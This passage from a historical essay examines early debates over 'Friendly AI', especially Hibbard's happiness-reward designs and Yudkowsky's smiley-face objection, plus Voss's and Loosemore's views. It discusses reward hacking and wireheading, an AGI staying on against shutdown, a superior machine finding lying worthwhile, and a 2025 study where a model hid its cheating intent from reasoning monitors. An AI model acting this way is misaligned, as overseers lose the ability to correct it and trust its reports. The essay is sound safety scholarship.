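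"I have the same complaint," Muehlhauser replied. He wished that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a paper like Chalmers's ten years earlier, and thought they could have. This was a substantial concession from the head of the Institute, because during those years Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel to give weight to an unpublished theory. Muehlhauser did not concede that the argument itself was wrong. He had joined the Institute in September 2011 and was writing up its basic ideas as quickly as he could.

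Goertzel's main, stronger complaint was that some of the Institute's core positions seemed almost certainly wrong and that he could not debate them properly because nobody had written down the case for them. When he asked, people told him he would find the arguments implicit in Yudkowsky's blog posts if he studied them long enough. He suspected that no clear argument existed, and perhaps that the Institute's staff had avoided writing one because they sensed its flaws.

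Muehlhauser asked Goertzel which claims he rejected in a recent Institute paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Goertzel mostly agreed with the paper, which claimed that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI might well follow, and that the result could be disastrous if uncontrolled and enormously beneficial if controlled. He noted that none of these claims amounted to the Scary Idea.

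His suspicion that the Institute had no argument at all goes too far. The selfish AI was an informal argument, but it gave a definite reason why successful tests might mislead a builder and showed how a silent failure could happen. The Institute had not shown in print why such a failure was almost certain, a gap Goertzel had been asking about since 2003.

Muehlhauser suspected that he and Goertzel disagreed at a deeper level about how to reason. Muehlhauser relied on logic, probability theory and decision theory, and on research into how people fail to follow them. Goertzel thought that ordinary scientific reasoning had a great track record and that Muehlhauser's more explicit method had none. He added that the usual mathematical arguments for probability theory assume more computing power than any real mind has. Muehlhauser answered that science had succeeded because it came closer to the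 ideal of probability theory than faith or tradition did.

Premise 3 does not depend on settling this. The calculation about the inspector uses only elementary probability, and a scientist who distrusts Muehlhauser's larger philosophy can still accept that a test proves little if good and bad machines both pass it. Finding realistic numbers to replace the invented ones is harder, and neither Muehlhauser's method nor Goertzel's could supply them without evidence about actual machines.

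Such machines were still some way off. Goertzel estimated that the OpenCog design was about half implemented. If the design was right, the finished system would be "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that people would still have to educate. He still had little time for theory, because he thought working towards AGI was more important and he also had to do other AI work to pay his mortgage and put his children through college. Nine years after the exchange on the AGI list, he had not yet done the experiments he was relying on to find out whether he needed a theory, and the Institute had not published the one meant to provide answers in advance.

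### Evidence from working systems

By 2026 developers had much more capable systems to experiment on, although these were mostly language models, which work very differently from Novamente. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating. Anyone who checked only the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated how well the penalty worked. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that training can make a fault harder to see. But the researchers noticed the problem and recommended against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, the kind of lesson that Goertzel expected builders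 to learn.

A result from August 2026 gives his approach more direct support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. They needed a way to measure each failure, but not a complete theory of machine morality. The programmer in Yudkowsky's story had no way to measure selfishness, because he measured cooperation and his selfish AI did well on that.

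## Human happiness as the machine's reward

Hibbard also needed something to measure, and he chose human happiness. He published the idea in a column for a computer graphics periodical in February 2001, two months before the first draft of CFAI. Yudkowsky attacked it in 2003, 2006 and 2008, and by 2012 Hibbard had changed much of it.

### The 2001 proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, started from Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. He thought laws were always ambiguous, and he worried that a machine governed by them would be like "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Brains learn by reinforcement, so an animal repeats what brings food and avoids what brings pain. A designer who cannot write reliable laws for a learning machine can still choose what it finds rewarding.

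Hibbard wanted the machine's basic emotion to be "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would produce it in stages:

1. They build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire what those machines have learned into more intelligent machines, as the source of reward. When people are happy, the machine becomes more likely to repeat what it did. When they are unhappy, it becomes less likely to.
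3. The intelligent machines learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and the predictions also serve as rewards. Engineers can add measures such as health and wealth.

The third stage allows for short-term pain. For example, a machine might vaccinate a crying child because it predicted that the child would be happier later.

Hibbard saw that rewarding a machine according to a single measure of happiness could go wrong. Suppose four people rate 8 out of 10 for happiness and a fifth rates 3, for an average of 7. If the fifth person dies, the average rises to 8, and so does the reward of a machine that maximises the average. Hibbard's model was a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. His 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, suggested a more exact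 remedy: keeping dead people in the calculation at the lowest possible value. The fifth person's death would then lower the average to 6.4.

He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any values that served its own interests, since people would not understand its thoughts well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and their own. Even a desire for company, which is part of human love, could make the machine a problem for people who want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted to be with it, so that it would try to be good company without forcing itself on anyone.

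Hibbard's design avoided one weakness of Goertzel's training scheme, in which Novamente's trainers had to supply pleasure themselves and the values they taught might fade when they left. Hibbard's machine would keep receiving its reward as long as there were people to observe. But the design depended entirely on what its recogniser classified as a happy person.

### Points 2 to 4 of the 2003 critique

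Hibbard thought the Institute had avoided this choice by leaving its own values undefined. The second point of his May 2003 critique concerned a short set of design guidelines that the Institute had published alongside CFAI. The guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and on the phrase "programmers' intentions", without a rigorous standard for any of them. A company could therefore define "good" as profitable and say it had followed the guidelines.

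His third objection was that CFAI did not specify what values should guide an AI's learning before it became superintelligent. In CFAI, an AI works out what Friendliness is by studying most of humanity. It separates the features that all human minds share from those that vary along a bell curve and those unique to one person, and uses the first two kinds to find a standard of altruism. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do this, after a great deal of learning, and that until then CFAI left the choice of values to the programmers, and so in practice to their employers.

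Hibbard's fourth point was that CFAI had an inadequate model of intelligence. It treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities as evidence comes in, but he considered sensory experience and reinforcement learning more fundamental. He thought brains developed reasoning to work out which earlier actions had led to a later reward. He concluded that the Institute had classed some ordinary parts of intelligence as safety features. For instance, CFAI's causal validity semantics required an AI to model the process that created it, which any sufficiently intelligent mind would do as part of modelling the world.

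Yudkowsky conceded much of the second and third points the next day. He wrote that CFAI was "confessedly incomplete" and that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he could not yet do this. He did not think a young AI should act in the real world at all, but if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said. He agreed with Hibbard that a theory of Friendly AI is unfinished until it specifies how to teach the AI.

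That was a large admission from Yudkowsky, who held that the theory had to come before the attempt. Hibbard and Goertzel each had a plan for teaching a machine, and two years after CFAI the Institute still lacked a complete one, though the gap in Yudkowsky's theory did not make Hibbard's plan safe. Yudkowsky also rejected the suggestion that companies would exploit the undefined words. He had written the guidelines for people who wanted to follow them, and he was more afraid of a well-meaning builder who got the definitions wrong.

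Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard conceded the fourth point. Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine and held that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard answered on 11 May that he had never proposed non-Bayesian reasoning, and that learning came before reasoning in brain evolution. Either way, a machine built to Hibbard's design would reason about how to get its reward, so its safety would still depend on the reward.

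### How a baby comes to love its mother

In the same message, Hibbard explained why he thought a simple reward could be enough. A baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As its mind grows, it forms a model of its mother and her surroundings, and connects those simple values to much richer values about her. Hibbard expected this to happen in "any truly intelligent AI". He thought a machine that started with simple measures of human happiness would come to value whatever makes people happy in the long run, and that its values would change as human values changed.

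Schoon asked why this elaboration should happen. He argued that a design ought to show that it would happen, in the right way and for the right reasons, because failure on any of these points could be disastrous for everyone. He pictured an AI that followed its instructions literally and filled people with "nano-serotonin-reuptake-inhibiting-bliss-bots", microscopic robots that would keep them blissful by altering their brain chemistry.

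Hibbard replied on 16 May that the elaboration was the same as the creation of subgoals in CFAI. An intelligent machine would learn that drugs make people happy only for a short time, so it would not use them. Schoon's phrase "the right reasons" was itself a value judgement, and Hibbard held that a mind can derive values only from other values, so any judgement about which values were right would have to come from the ones the machine started with. He hoped that rewarding the machine for human happiness would keep people "in the loop" when it designed its successors.

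The comparison with subgoals damages his case. A subgoal is worth pursuing only while it serves the goal above it. A machine that promotes family life because families produce smiles will stop promoting it when it finds a better source of smiles. Grown children do not usually treat their mothers like this, because they have come to care about their mothers for their own sake. Hibbard needed the machine to change in the same way, but creating subgoals does not produce that change. His answer about drugs has a similar limit. Existing drugs wear off or do harm, but a superintelligence might design one that did neither.

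By 29 May, Hibbard had drafted his regulation, which still based the machine's reward on faces, voices and body language, as in 2001. That day, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine could satisfy this reward with a euphoric drug or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", in a passage that Hibbard quoted the next day. One quintillion would be about 160 million mannequins for every person then alive. If the recogniser scored each of them as a happy human, the machine would gain far more reward by making them than by improving every life on Earth.

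Hibbard answered that a tight loop between a stimulus and an immediate reward had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness meant a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness meant loneliness, poor health or addiction. He said, for example, that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

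But the machine in Yudkowsky's example would need long and careful planning to manufacture a quintillion of anything, so it is not reacting to an immediate stimulus. Hibbard's marriage does show that a mind can begin with simple rewards and end up caring about a person, but that was a human mind, with everything else that evolution had built into it. According to the Institute's premise 4, those extra parts will not appear in a machine by themselves.

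Hibbard's other, more troublesome reply was that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one tied to something the machine can detect. He believed the Institute had left its supergoal vague for this reason, and that the vagueness gave anyone with selfish motives a loophole. Yudkowsky had just said that a finished theory must reduce to sensory information and computations, so his own definition would be grounded too. He had not shown how to write one that mannequins could not satisfy.

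Yudkowsky and Hibbard still disagreed at the end. Yudkowsky said that if he were in the habit of proposing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard said that such a ban would make AI safe by making it unintelligent.

### The tank classifier

By June 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether a sufficiently powerful AI with this reward would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard complained that this was unfair. Yudkowsky explained on 6 June that the editors wanted him to name people who held the views he was criticising. He did not like to hold anyone to an email written in half an hour, but Hibbard had published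 his idea in a journal. Yudkowsky would have preferred to use AIXI as his example, but it would have taken too long to explain.

The chapter also referred to a US Army experiment with neural networks. Yudkowsky told the story more fully two years later in *Magical Categories*, an essay about his dispute with Hibbard. Researchers wanted a network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other 100 photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

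Yudkowsky had seen several versions of this story but had never found an original source, so he presented it as a parable that might or might not be true. In it, the researchers sensibly kept back half of their photographs for testing, but the precaution failed because those photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days as the rest.

Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would certainly not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed the same way if it had learned from the same photographs.

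His explanation depends on the difference between telling two things apart and classifying them as someone wishes. A computer can easily tell two photographs apart by comparing them dot by dot. Deciding whether they belong in the same class requires a purpose, which the photographs do not contain. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs with the same labels, a network that learned to find tanks would have looked stupid.

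Even for very small pictures, labeled examples can leave many possible rules open. A black-and-white picture two dots wide and two dots high can take 16 forms, and there are 65,536 possible rules for sorting those forms into "yes" and "no". If a teacher labels ten of the forms, 64 rules still fit those labels, because the other six could each be "yes" or "no". *Magical Categories* uses a picture of 256 dots by 256, which can take 2 to the power of 65,536 forms, and the number of rules is 2 to the power of that number. No teacher could label enough pictures to leave only one rule, so the learner has to start with a preference for some rules over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. People can learn words from a few examples because their biases are similar, but a machine's may be different.

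### Three smiles and twelve other things

In the message of 12 June, Yudkowsky applied this to Hibbard's reward with two imaginary datasets. An AI learns from the first, which is fully labelled, early in its development. It encounters the second, which is unlabelled, after it has become a superintelligence.

| Kind of item | In training | Met later | Rule the teachers want | Another rule that fits the training |
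|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | 3, labelled "yes" | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| Molecular smiley face | 0 | 3 | Reject | Accept |
| Dog | 6, labelled "no" | 3 | Reject | Reject |
| Cat | 3, labelled "no" | 3 | Reject | Reject |
| Boat | 2, labelled "no" | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| Car | 1, labelled "no" | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| Galaxy | 0 | 3 | Reject | Reject |
| Nanofactory | 0 | 2 | Reject | Reject |
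| Total accepted | 3 of 15 | | 2 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Both rules sort the 15 training items correctly, so the teachers cannot tell from the AI's answers which one it has learned. The second set contains three new kinds of item. Even if the AI treats the familiar kinds as before, it can accept or reject each new kind, which gives eight possible rules. Yudkowsky concluded that extra intelligence would not help, because no amount of thinking about the second set would reveal which rule the teachers had in mind.

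An intelligent machine could find that out in other ways, such as by asking them, but it would need a reason to base its reward on their answer. In the 2001 design it has none, because the engineers have already fixed the recogniser.

The argument then concerns the first try. Teachers can normally wait for a pupil who has learned the wrong rule to make a mistake, and then correct it. But a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so even if it hides nothing, its teachers never see one to mark as wrong. By the time it can make them, it is a superintelligence. People will then frown at what it is doing, but as Yudkowsky put it, a vast number of smiley faces will outweigh their "frantic frowns".

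Adding smiley faces to the training set with the label "no" would teach the machine to reject them, but not mannequins, realistic masks or anything else that nobody had thought to include. The teachers would need to anticipate what a far more inventive mind might make, or find a learner whose inductive bias matched their own. On the evidence available in 2006, neither side could say how likely such a match was. Yudkowsky had shown that a machine could learn the wrong rule from good examples, but he had not shown that this would happen.

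### Consensus and contradiction

Hibbard made three replies. On 7 June he asked Yudkowsky to decide whether reinforcement learning would fail to produce intelligence or would produce intelligence that was unfriendly. If he meant the second, he should attack the idea in its strongest form. Hibbard listed six conditions for a fair test:

- The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how.
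- It counts the dead at the lowest possible value.
- It combines people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason simply to change their number.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It models how people affect one another's happiness.

Yudkowsky called this "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". The remark was rude, but it fits the conditions about the dead, the numbers and the weights, which specify how the machine adds up happiness and don't help if it is adding up the wrong things. The first condition would help a great deal, but it assumes the point in dispute. Yudkowsky said that "recognize as accurately as any human" made the right answer sound like a feature of the data, and suggested "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard agreed on 15 June that this wording was better.

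His second reply was that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself, because the AI was intelligent enough to take over the galaxy yet too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a human being. "Inconsistent assumptions can be used to demonstrate anything," he wrote. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard 2006), on his website, repeated the charge, accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason" and pointed out that even simple networks could be trained to separate smiley faces from human ones.

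The charge is unfair because the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario isn't mistaken about the world. It can distinguish a smiley face from a person, and it makes smiley faces because its recogniser rewards them. Under the 2001 proposal, the engineers complete that recogniser before wiring it into a more intelligent machine, so the machine's later understanding of people doesn't improve the recogniser.

Hibbard's third reply, about consensus, was better. People disagree about borderline cases, but they agree well enough to understand one another, and hardly anyone would call a molecular smiley face human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if their agreement was its reward. He also insisted that reinforcement learning was a general framework rather than a particular algorithm, and that human brains showed it could work, so Yudkowsky had no right to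 assume a crude version.

In that third reply, Hibbard no longer defended his 2001 proposal. He had given up hard-wired recognition by then, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the old column, although he saw no chance of that happening. He wanted Yudkowsky to criticise his 2004 design instead. Yudkowsky offered to mention it in a footnote, but said that it had the same fault and that no paragraph in the newer paper would make as much sense to an outside reader.

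### The two-layer design

In the 2004 paper, Hibbard divided the machine's learning between two sets of processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The other learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first set currently defines it. Hibbard thought this would be safer than fixed recognition in a world that intelligent machines were changing. He wrote that human values work in a similar way, because people depend on one another's expressions and keep learning to read them. He also wanted the machine to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it would not pursue immediate pleasure that led to later misery.

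The design fixes a defect in Hibbard's 2001 machine, which had no way for people's objections to change its definition of happiness. Under the new design, if a machine of modest ability started to count dolls as happy people, the people around it would object, and it would revise its definition in response. They could keep correcting it as long as it noticed and recorded what they said.

Yudkowsky objected that the same problem now applied to the word "agreement". A machine designed to seek agreement could produce it artificially, for example with the molecular speakers he imagined chirping "Yes! Good job!" The young machine could not build these either, so again nobody would have taught it that they do not count as agreement.

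The phrase "currently recognized" adds another difficulty. Suppose the machine follows the majority of those it recognises as human, and it recognises 100 people. If it also wrongly accepts three talking dolls, the people can outvote them. But if it accepts 300 dolls that approve of everything, the people lose by three to one. The machine will then treat their objections as errors and learn to recognise more dolls.

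Whether the machine would try to bring this about depends on which definition of happiness its acting processes use to judge a plan that would change the definition. Hibbard did not settle this in 2004. If the processes use today's definition, a world full of dolls has no value, because people today do not regard dolls as happy humans. If they add up the rewards they will actually receive, as reinforcement learners normally do, the same plan has a high value. The design is considerably safer if they use today's definition, but it still fails if that definition already contains a gap like the one in Yudkowsky's datasets.

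Developers of language models now commonly use a method that resembles the two layers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers choose the people who compare the answers, so the language model cannot substitute dolls for them. But it can still learn to win approval it doesn't deserve, for example through sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten failures in small models, including sycophancy. Yudkowsky's warning about rewarding agreement therefore describes a fault that occurs in practice. So far it has occurred in machines that people can retrain, where Hibbard expected continued learning to help.

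### "Magical Categories"

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky attributed Hibbard's sense that the smiley-face example was absurd to two mistakes. People underestimate how complicated their concepts are, because they rarely notice the values they use to decide a new case. They also expect other minds to find the same options stupid. Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard knew at once that a molecular smiley face should not count as a smile because he knew what he wanted his machine to do. Someone sorting works of art might say that the Mona Lisa was obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

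New technology can also create cases that no earlier example settles. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who was at the center of a dispute over ending her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help a machine settle that question, because nobody was on life support then. This weakens Hibbard's appeal to consensus, because people agree about the cases they know, but a superintelligence would produce many they had never considered, and it would have no consensus to learn from on some of them.

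The essay then grants that Hibbard might succeed in teaching a machine exactly which facial expressions are smiles. The machine would behave well while it was weak, since it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Later it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. This objection is separate from the one about datasets, because here the machine has learned the intended concept perfectly. The disaster follows because smiles are only a sign of what Hibbard wanted, so more examples or a better smile recogniser would not help. A machine that valued long-term happiness, as Hibbard now proposed, would avoid this particular outcome if it had learned what happiness is.

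Yudkowsky answered the two-layer design in a few lines. Even if it worked, he wrote, the AI would make a horde of things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. He did not consider whether the machine might judge this plan by the definition it held beforehand. He described the general problem as one of communication, because builders have to convey the boundaries of a concept like "good", and no set of examples can fully mark them out. He said the problem had deep solutions but no quick repairs, and left the solutions for another time.

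Some readers agreed with the principle but disliked the example. One suggested instead an AI that put a drug in the water supply and made everyone deeply content. Another, whom a later commenter identified as Shane Legg, thought rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea because the goal was too shallow. But he agreed with Hibbard that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He thought a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but it would not mistake them for happy people.

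Legg's distinction settles part of the disagreement. A very intelligent machine will understand what people mean by happiness, as Hibbard said, but its reward may still come from something else, as Yudkowsky said. Hibbard's plan works only if someone connects the reward to the machine's mature understanding instead of to the crude signs it learned first. This problem became the subject of Hibbard's later research.

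### Hibbard's later designs

By 2012 Hibbard no longer defended rewards that reach a machine from outside. He had read papers by Daniel Dewey and by two other AI researchers, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets a machine alter what it observes. Hibbard (2011) summarised their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Let P be the machine's estimate of the probability that the box exists. If the machine uses the box, it can expect a reward of at least P, since a working box always shows it the maximum reward of 1. Suppose it would earn 0.8 by not using the box when the box exists. If it doesn't use the box, it can expect at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Using the box is better whenever P is above about 0.83, and the machine can raise P by exploring, so it will choose to deceive itself.

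Hibbard proposed computing the value of an outcome in two steps. The machine first infers a model of the world from everything it has observed and done. It then evaluates the world described by the model, rather than its latest observations. He used his dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and cared whether they were happy. A delusion that made him see happy dogs would spoil his knowledge of the real ones, so he had a reason to avoid it.

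The new design was Hibbard's most precise answer to Schoon's 2003 question about why simple values would develop into richer ones in the right way. It addresses only some of the failures that Yudkowsky described. It removes a machine's reason to fake its own observations, since doing so would make its picture of the world inaccurate. It does not address the machine that builds mannequins, because that machine's picture of the world is accurate. Hibbard acknowledged that designers would have to specify in advance what the machine should look for in a model it had not yet learned. They might describe a person in words, pictures or recordings and have the machine search its model for a match, but deciding what counts as a match raises the classification problem again.

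Hibbard later wrote in a list of his publications that the paper "solves the 'wireheading' problem", in which a machine stimulates its own reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) disputed this, because some ways of valuing states of the world directly favour states in which the machine deludes itself. Basing value on the world model therefore does not guarantee that a machine will avoid wireheading. Hibbard replied privately that his functions were different in spirit from the ones the 2016 paper analysed.

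Hibbard had also discussed the change with the Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, which ran from April to July, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) agreed that any summary of human values a person could write would be inaccurate. Hibbard compared such summaries to the grammar rules that linguists had written for computers, which worked less well than statistical learning from real language. He accepted that Dewey, Ring and Orseau had found problems with standard reinforcement learning, but he still thought that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values.

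Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard then argued more modestly that a machine that combined people's values in any reasonable way, even an imperfect one, would avoid human extinction, because nearly everyone regards it as one of the worst possible outcomes. Muehlhauser replied that some philosophers would prefer painless extinction to continued suffering, and that the machine would still need to know what counts as a human. Hibbard could discount a few philosophers, since his method combined everyone's values. The second objection was harder for him, because it was the one Yudkowsky had made with dolls and smiley faces. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution, and that he worried more about a machine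 that learned human values accurately and served only its wealthy owners.

He and the Institute had become friendly by the end of that year. In September he posted "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", about the column in which he had made the original proposal. In December the Institute gave another of his papers its prize for the best work on AGI safety at a conference, and he became one of its research associates.

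Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning about machines that follow simple instructions to harmful ends. He now wanted machines to learn human values statistically. The two-layer design had left open the problem that a machine able to change people may find it easier to alter their standards than to meet them. To address this, Hibbard proposed judging the outcome at one time by the values of people at another. If a machine considered drugging everyone into contentment, it could evaluate the plan by the values people held before they took the drug. The drugged population's approval would then earn it nothing. This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but the machine must still have learned their values correctly and from the right people.

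## Whether a well-designed general intelligence would need a separate safety theory

Hibbard and Goertzel accepted that someone would have to give a machine its concern for people, through a reward or lessons. Voss thought a rational machine would already have many of the virtues and lack the instincts that make people dangerous. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who debated the Institute's supporters on the SL4 list in 2005, thought a mind that understood its own motives would probably choose good ones. He later argued that the right architecture would keep those motives stable. If Voss or Loosemore was right, premise 4 is false, and designing the intelligence well would also provide most of the safety.

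### Voss on an AGI's motives

In an article for the first issue of a Terasem journal, Voss (2006) wrote that he found an AGI without a mind of its own more frightening than one with. He reasoned that an AGI that is purely a tool is only as moral as its user, while one with its own mind may be benign and rational. He saw little evidence that an AGI would harm people unless somebody designed it to, but he thought it would matter whether his own company or the military built the first one.

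Voss doubted that AGIs would want life, liberty or the pursuit of happiness, because he regarded those desires as products of evolution. He thought AGIs would lack the survival instincts that often make people behave badly, and that they were "unlikely to have their own agendas".

The Institute agreed that a machine would not start with malice, but by the same reasoning, under premise 4, it would not start with kindness either. Voss's argument therefore implies an indifferent machine, which the Institute thought would be deadly if it were powerful.

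A machine may also act to preserve itself without having a survival instinct. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued this in September 2007 at the Institute's Singularity Summit, where Voss also spoke. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report for *Reason* magazine, lists the four drives he expected self-improving AIs to have: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. For example, if an AGI looking for a cure had a 60% chance of success if it kept running and a 10% chance if its owners switched it off, it would have a reason to stay on even though nobody had given it a fear of death.

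Voss could answer that an AGI with no agenda would give advice when asked instead of pursuing a cure in this way. Omohundro's argument barely applies to such a machine, but by Voss's own reasoning that machine is a tool, which was the case that frightened him. An AGI that refuses to help a murderer must prefer some outcomes to others, and those preferences may give it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Voss needed an AGI that cared enough to refuse bad orders but would never resist good ones, and he did not explain how it would come to be that way.

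Voss considered that he might be wrong about AGIs' motives. If they did want life, power and protection, he wrote, they would be "quite capable of looking after themselves", by which he meant that they would not need legal protection. But the remark also implies premise 2, because a machine that can look after itself in this sense can prevent people from correcting it.

### Whether greater rationality brings better morals

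Voss had spent a good deal of time trying to work out a moral system based on reason, and he said this work lay behind his belief that an AGI would inherently have many moral virtues. In the 2006 article, he called honesty and integrity "just a by-product of rationality". Podbean's *About Peter Voss* lists *True Morality – Rational Principles for Optimal Living* among his essays, along with a piece on the Institute's guidelines.

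Most of Voss's examples concern people. He argued that everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, but that people make short-term decisions, such as starting wars, that have the opposite result. He thought an AGI could help them think through the consequences, for example by asking a man about to lose his temper whether this was really a smart thing to do. Voss admitted that he had not explored the subject far, though he had "a strong sense" that AGIs would make people more moral.

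This is plausible for people who already have the good aims that Voss attributed to them, because better reasoning helps them act on those aims. But better reasoning would help a machine with other aims just as much, since reasoning about an action's consequences doesn't determine whether they are worth having.

Omohundro used "rational" in a narrower sense in his talk. According to the text at Self-Aware Systems (2007), a rational system takes whichever action most increases the likelihood of what it values. He drew on work by John von Neumann, Leonard Savage and others, who started from axioms about consistent choice. Those axioms rule out an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but not one that prefers paperclips to people. Rationality in this sense cannot supply the morals. If Voss meant something that includes concern for others, he had to show that a machine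 would have it.

Honesty illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a liar gains 10 units of whatever they want by telling a lie and loses 100 if caught. Lying is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below 10%. A person whose friends would catch half of such lies is better off being honest, but a machine so far ahead of people that they would catch one lie in a thousand is better off lying, unless it values honesty for its own sake. Rationality leads to honesty among rough equals, but Voss expected AGIs to surpass people quickly.

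Voss also expected people to rely more and more on their AGIs. He wrote that people would soon be unable to tell an AGI's decisions from their own, and would be better off for it. Bailey, who heard Voss describe such an assistant at the Summit, wondered whether he could really ignore suggestions from anything so clever. People would be giving up control voluntarily, which is safe only if the AGI's values are good.

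Yudkowsky had once been closer to Voss's position than his later writings suggest. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) mentioned that he had earlier been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. People on his side of the argument also still had some trust in machine reasoning. Schoon wrote in 2003 that the most capable thinker available should choose the values of each new AI, and that this thinker would eventually be an AI itself, provided it understood values well enough.

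Voss could have responded to the Institute's answer by showing that any sufficiently rational agent comes to care about people, whatever it wanted at the start. Or he could have shown that the AGI his company was building would start with aims that clear thinking improves, as he believed it improves human aims. The second, more modest claim is easier to believe, but proving it requires explaining how those aims get into the machine, which is much of what the Institute meant by a theory of Friendliness.

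### Whether Voss thought the theory premature

In 2006 Voss expected AGI in three to six years. He thought that once it reached a "ready-to-learn stage" it would surpass human abilities very quickly, leaving governments no time to outlaw it. By Bailey's account, he said at the Summit the following year that AGI was almost certainly less than ten years away and quite likely less than five. Both forecasts proved wrong, but they show how much his position depended on premise 4 being false. Goertzel and Hibbard hoped for time to teach and correct a young machine, but Voss accepted something close to the Institute's fast takeoff, so his machine would have to have a good character almost from the beginning.

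Voss did not expect his AGI to have much of a childhood. He said it would be "extremely naïve" in some ways, because it would never go to kindergarten, play with friends or have its dog die. Goertzel and Bugaj thought a machine needed roughly this kind of experience before it could understand moral principles. Voss said that lacking it would limit what the machine knew about life, but he did not treat this as a danger.

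The evidence that Voss thought a theory of Friendliness premature is second-hand and incomplete. Schoon noted that Voss disagreed with the Institute but did not report his reasons. Voss's plans in 2006 show that he was willing to go ahead without a finished theory. He may have thought, like Goertzel, that a theory could come only after experiments. But someone who believes that virtue follows from rationality would consider a theory unnecessary at any time, not just premature.

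### Loosemore's curious machine

Loosemore tried to explain how intelligence might lead a machine to good motives that nobody had given it. In August 2005, Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, described a mind with two parts: an intelligence, and beneath it a motivational system that determines what gives it pleasure. The default motive is curiosity, without which the machine "just lies in the crib and dribbles". His argument then runs as follows:

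1. The machine reads about motivation in humans and machines, inspects its own blueprint and finds nothing but curiosity.
2. It realises that its pleasure comes from a module, and that it could build other modules and enjoy anything at all, including making paperclips.
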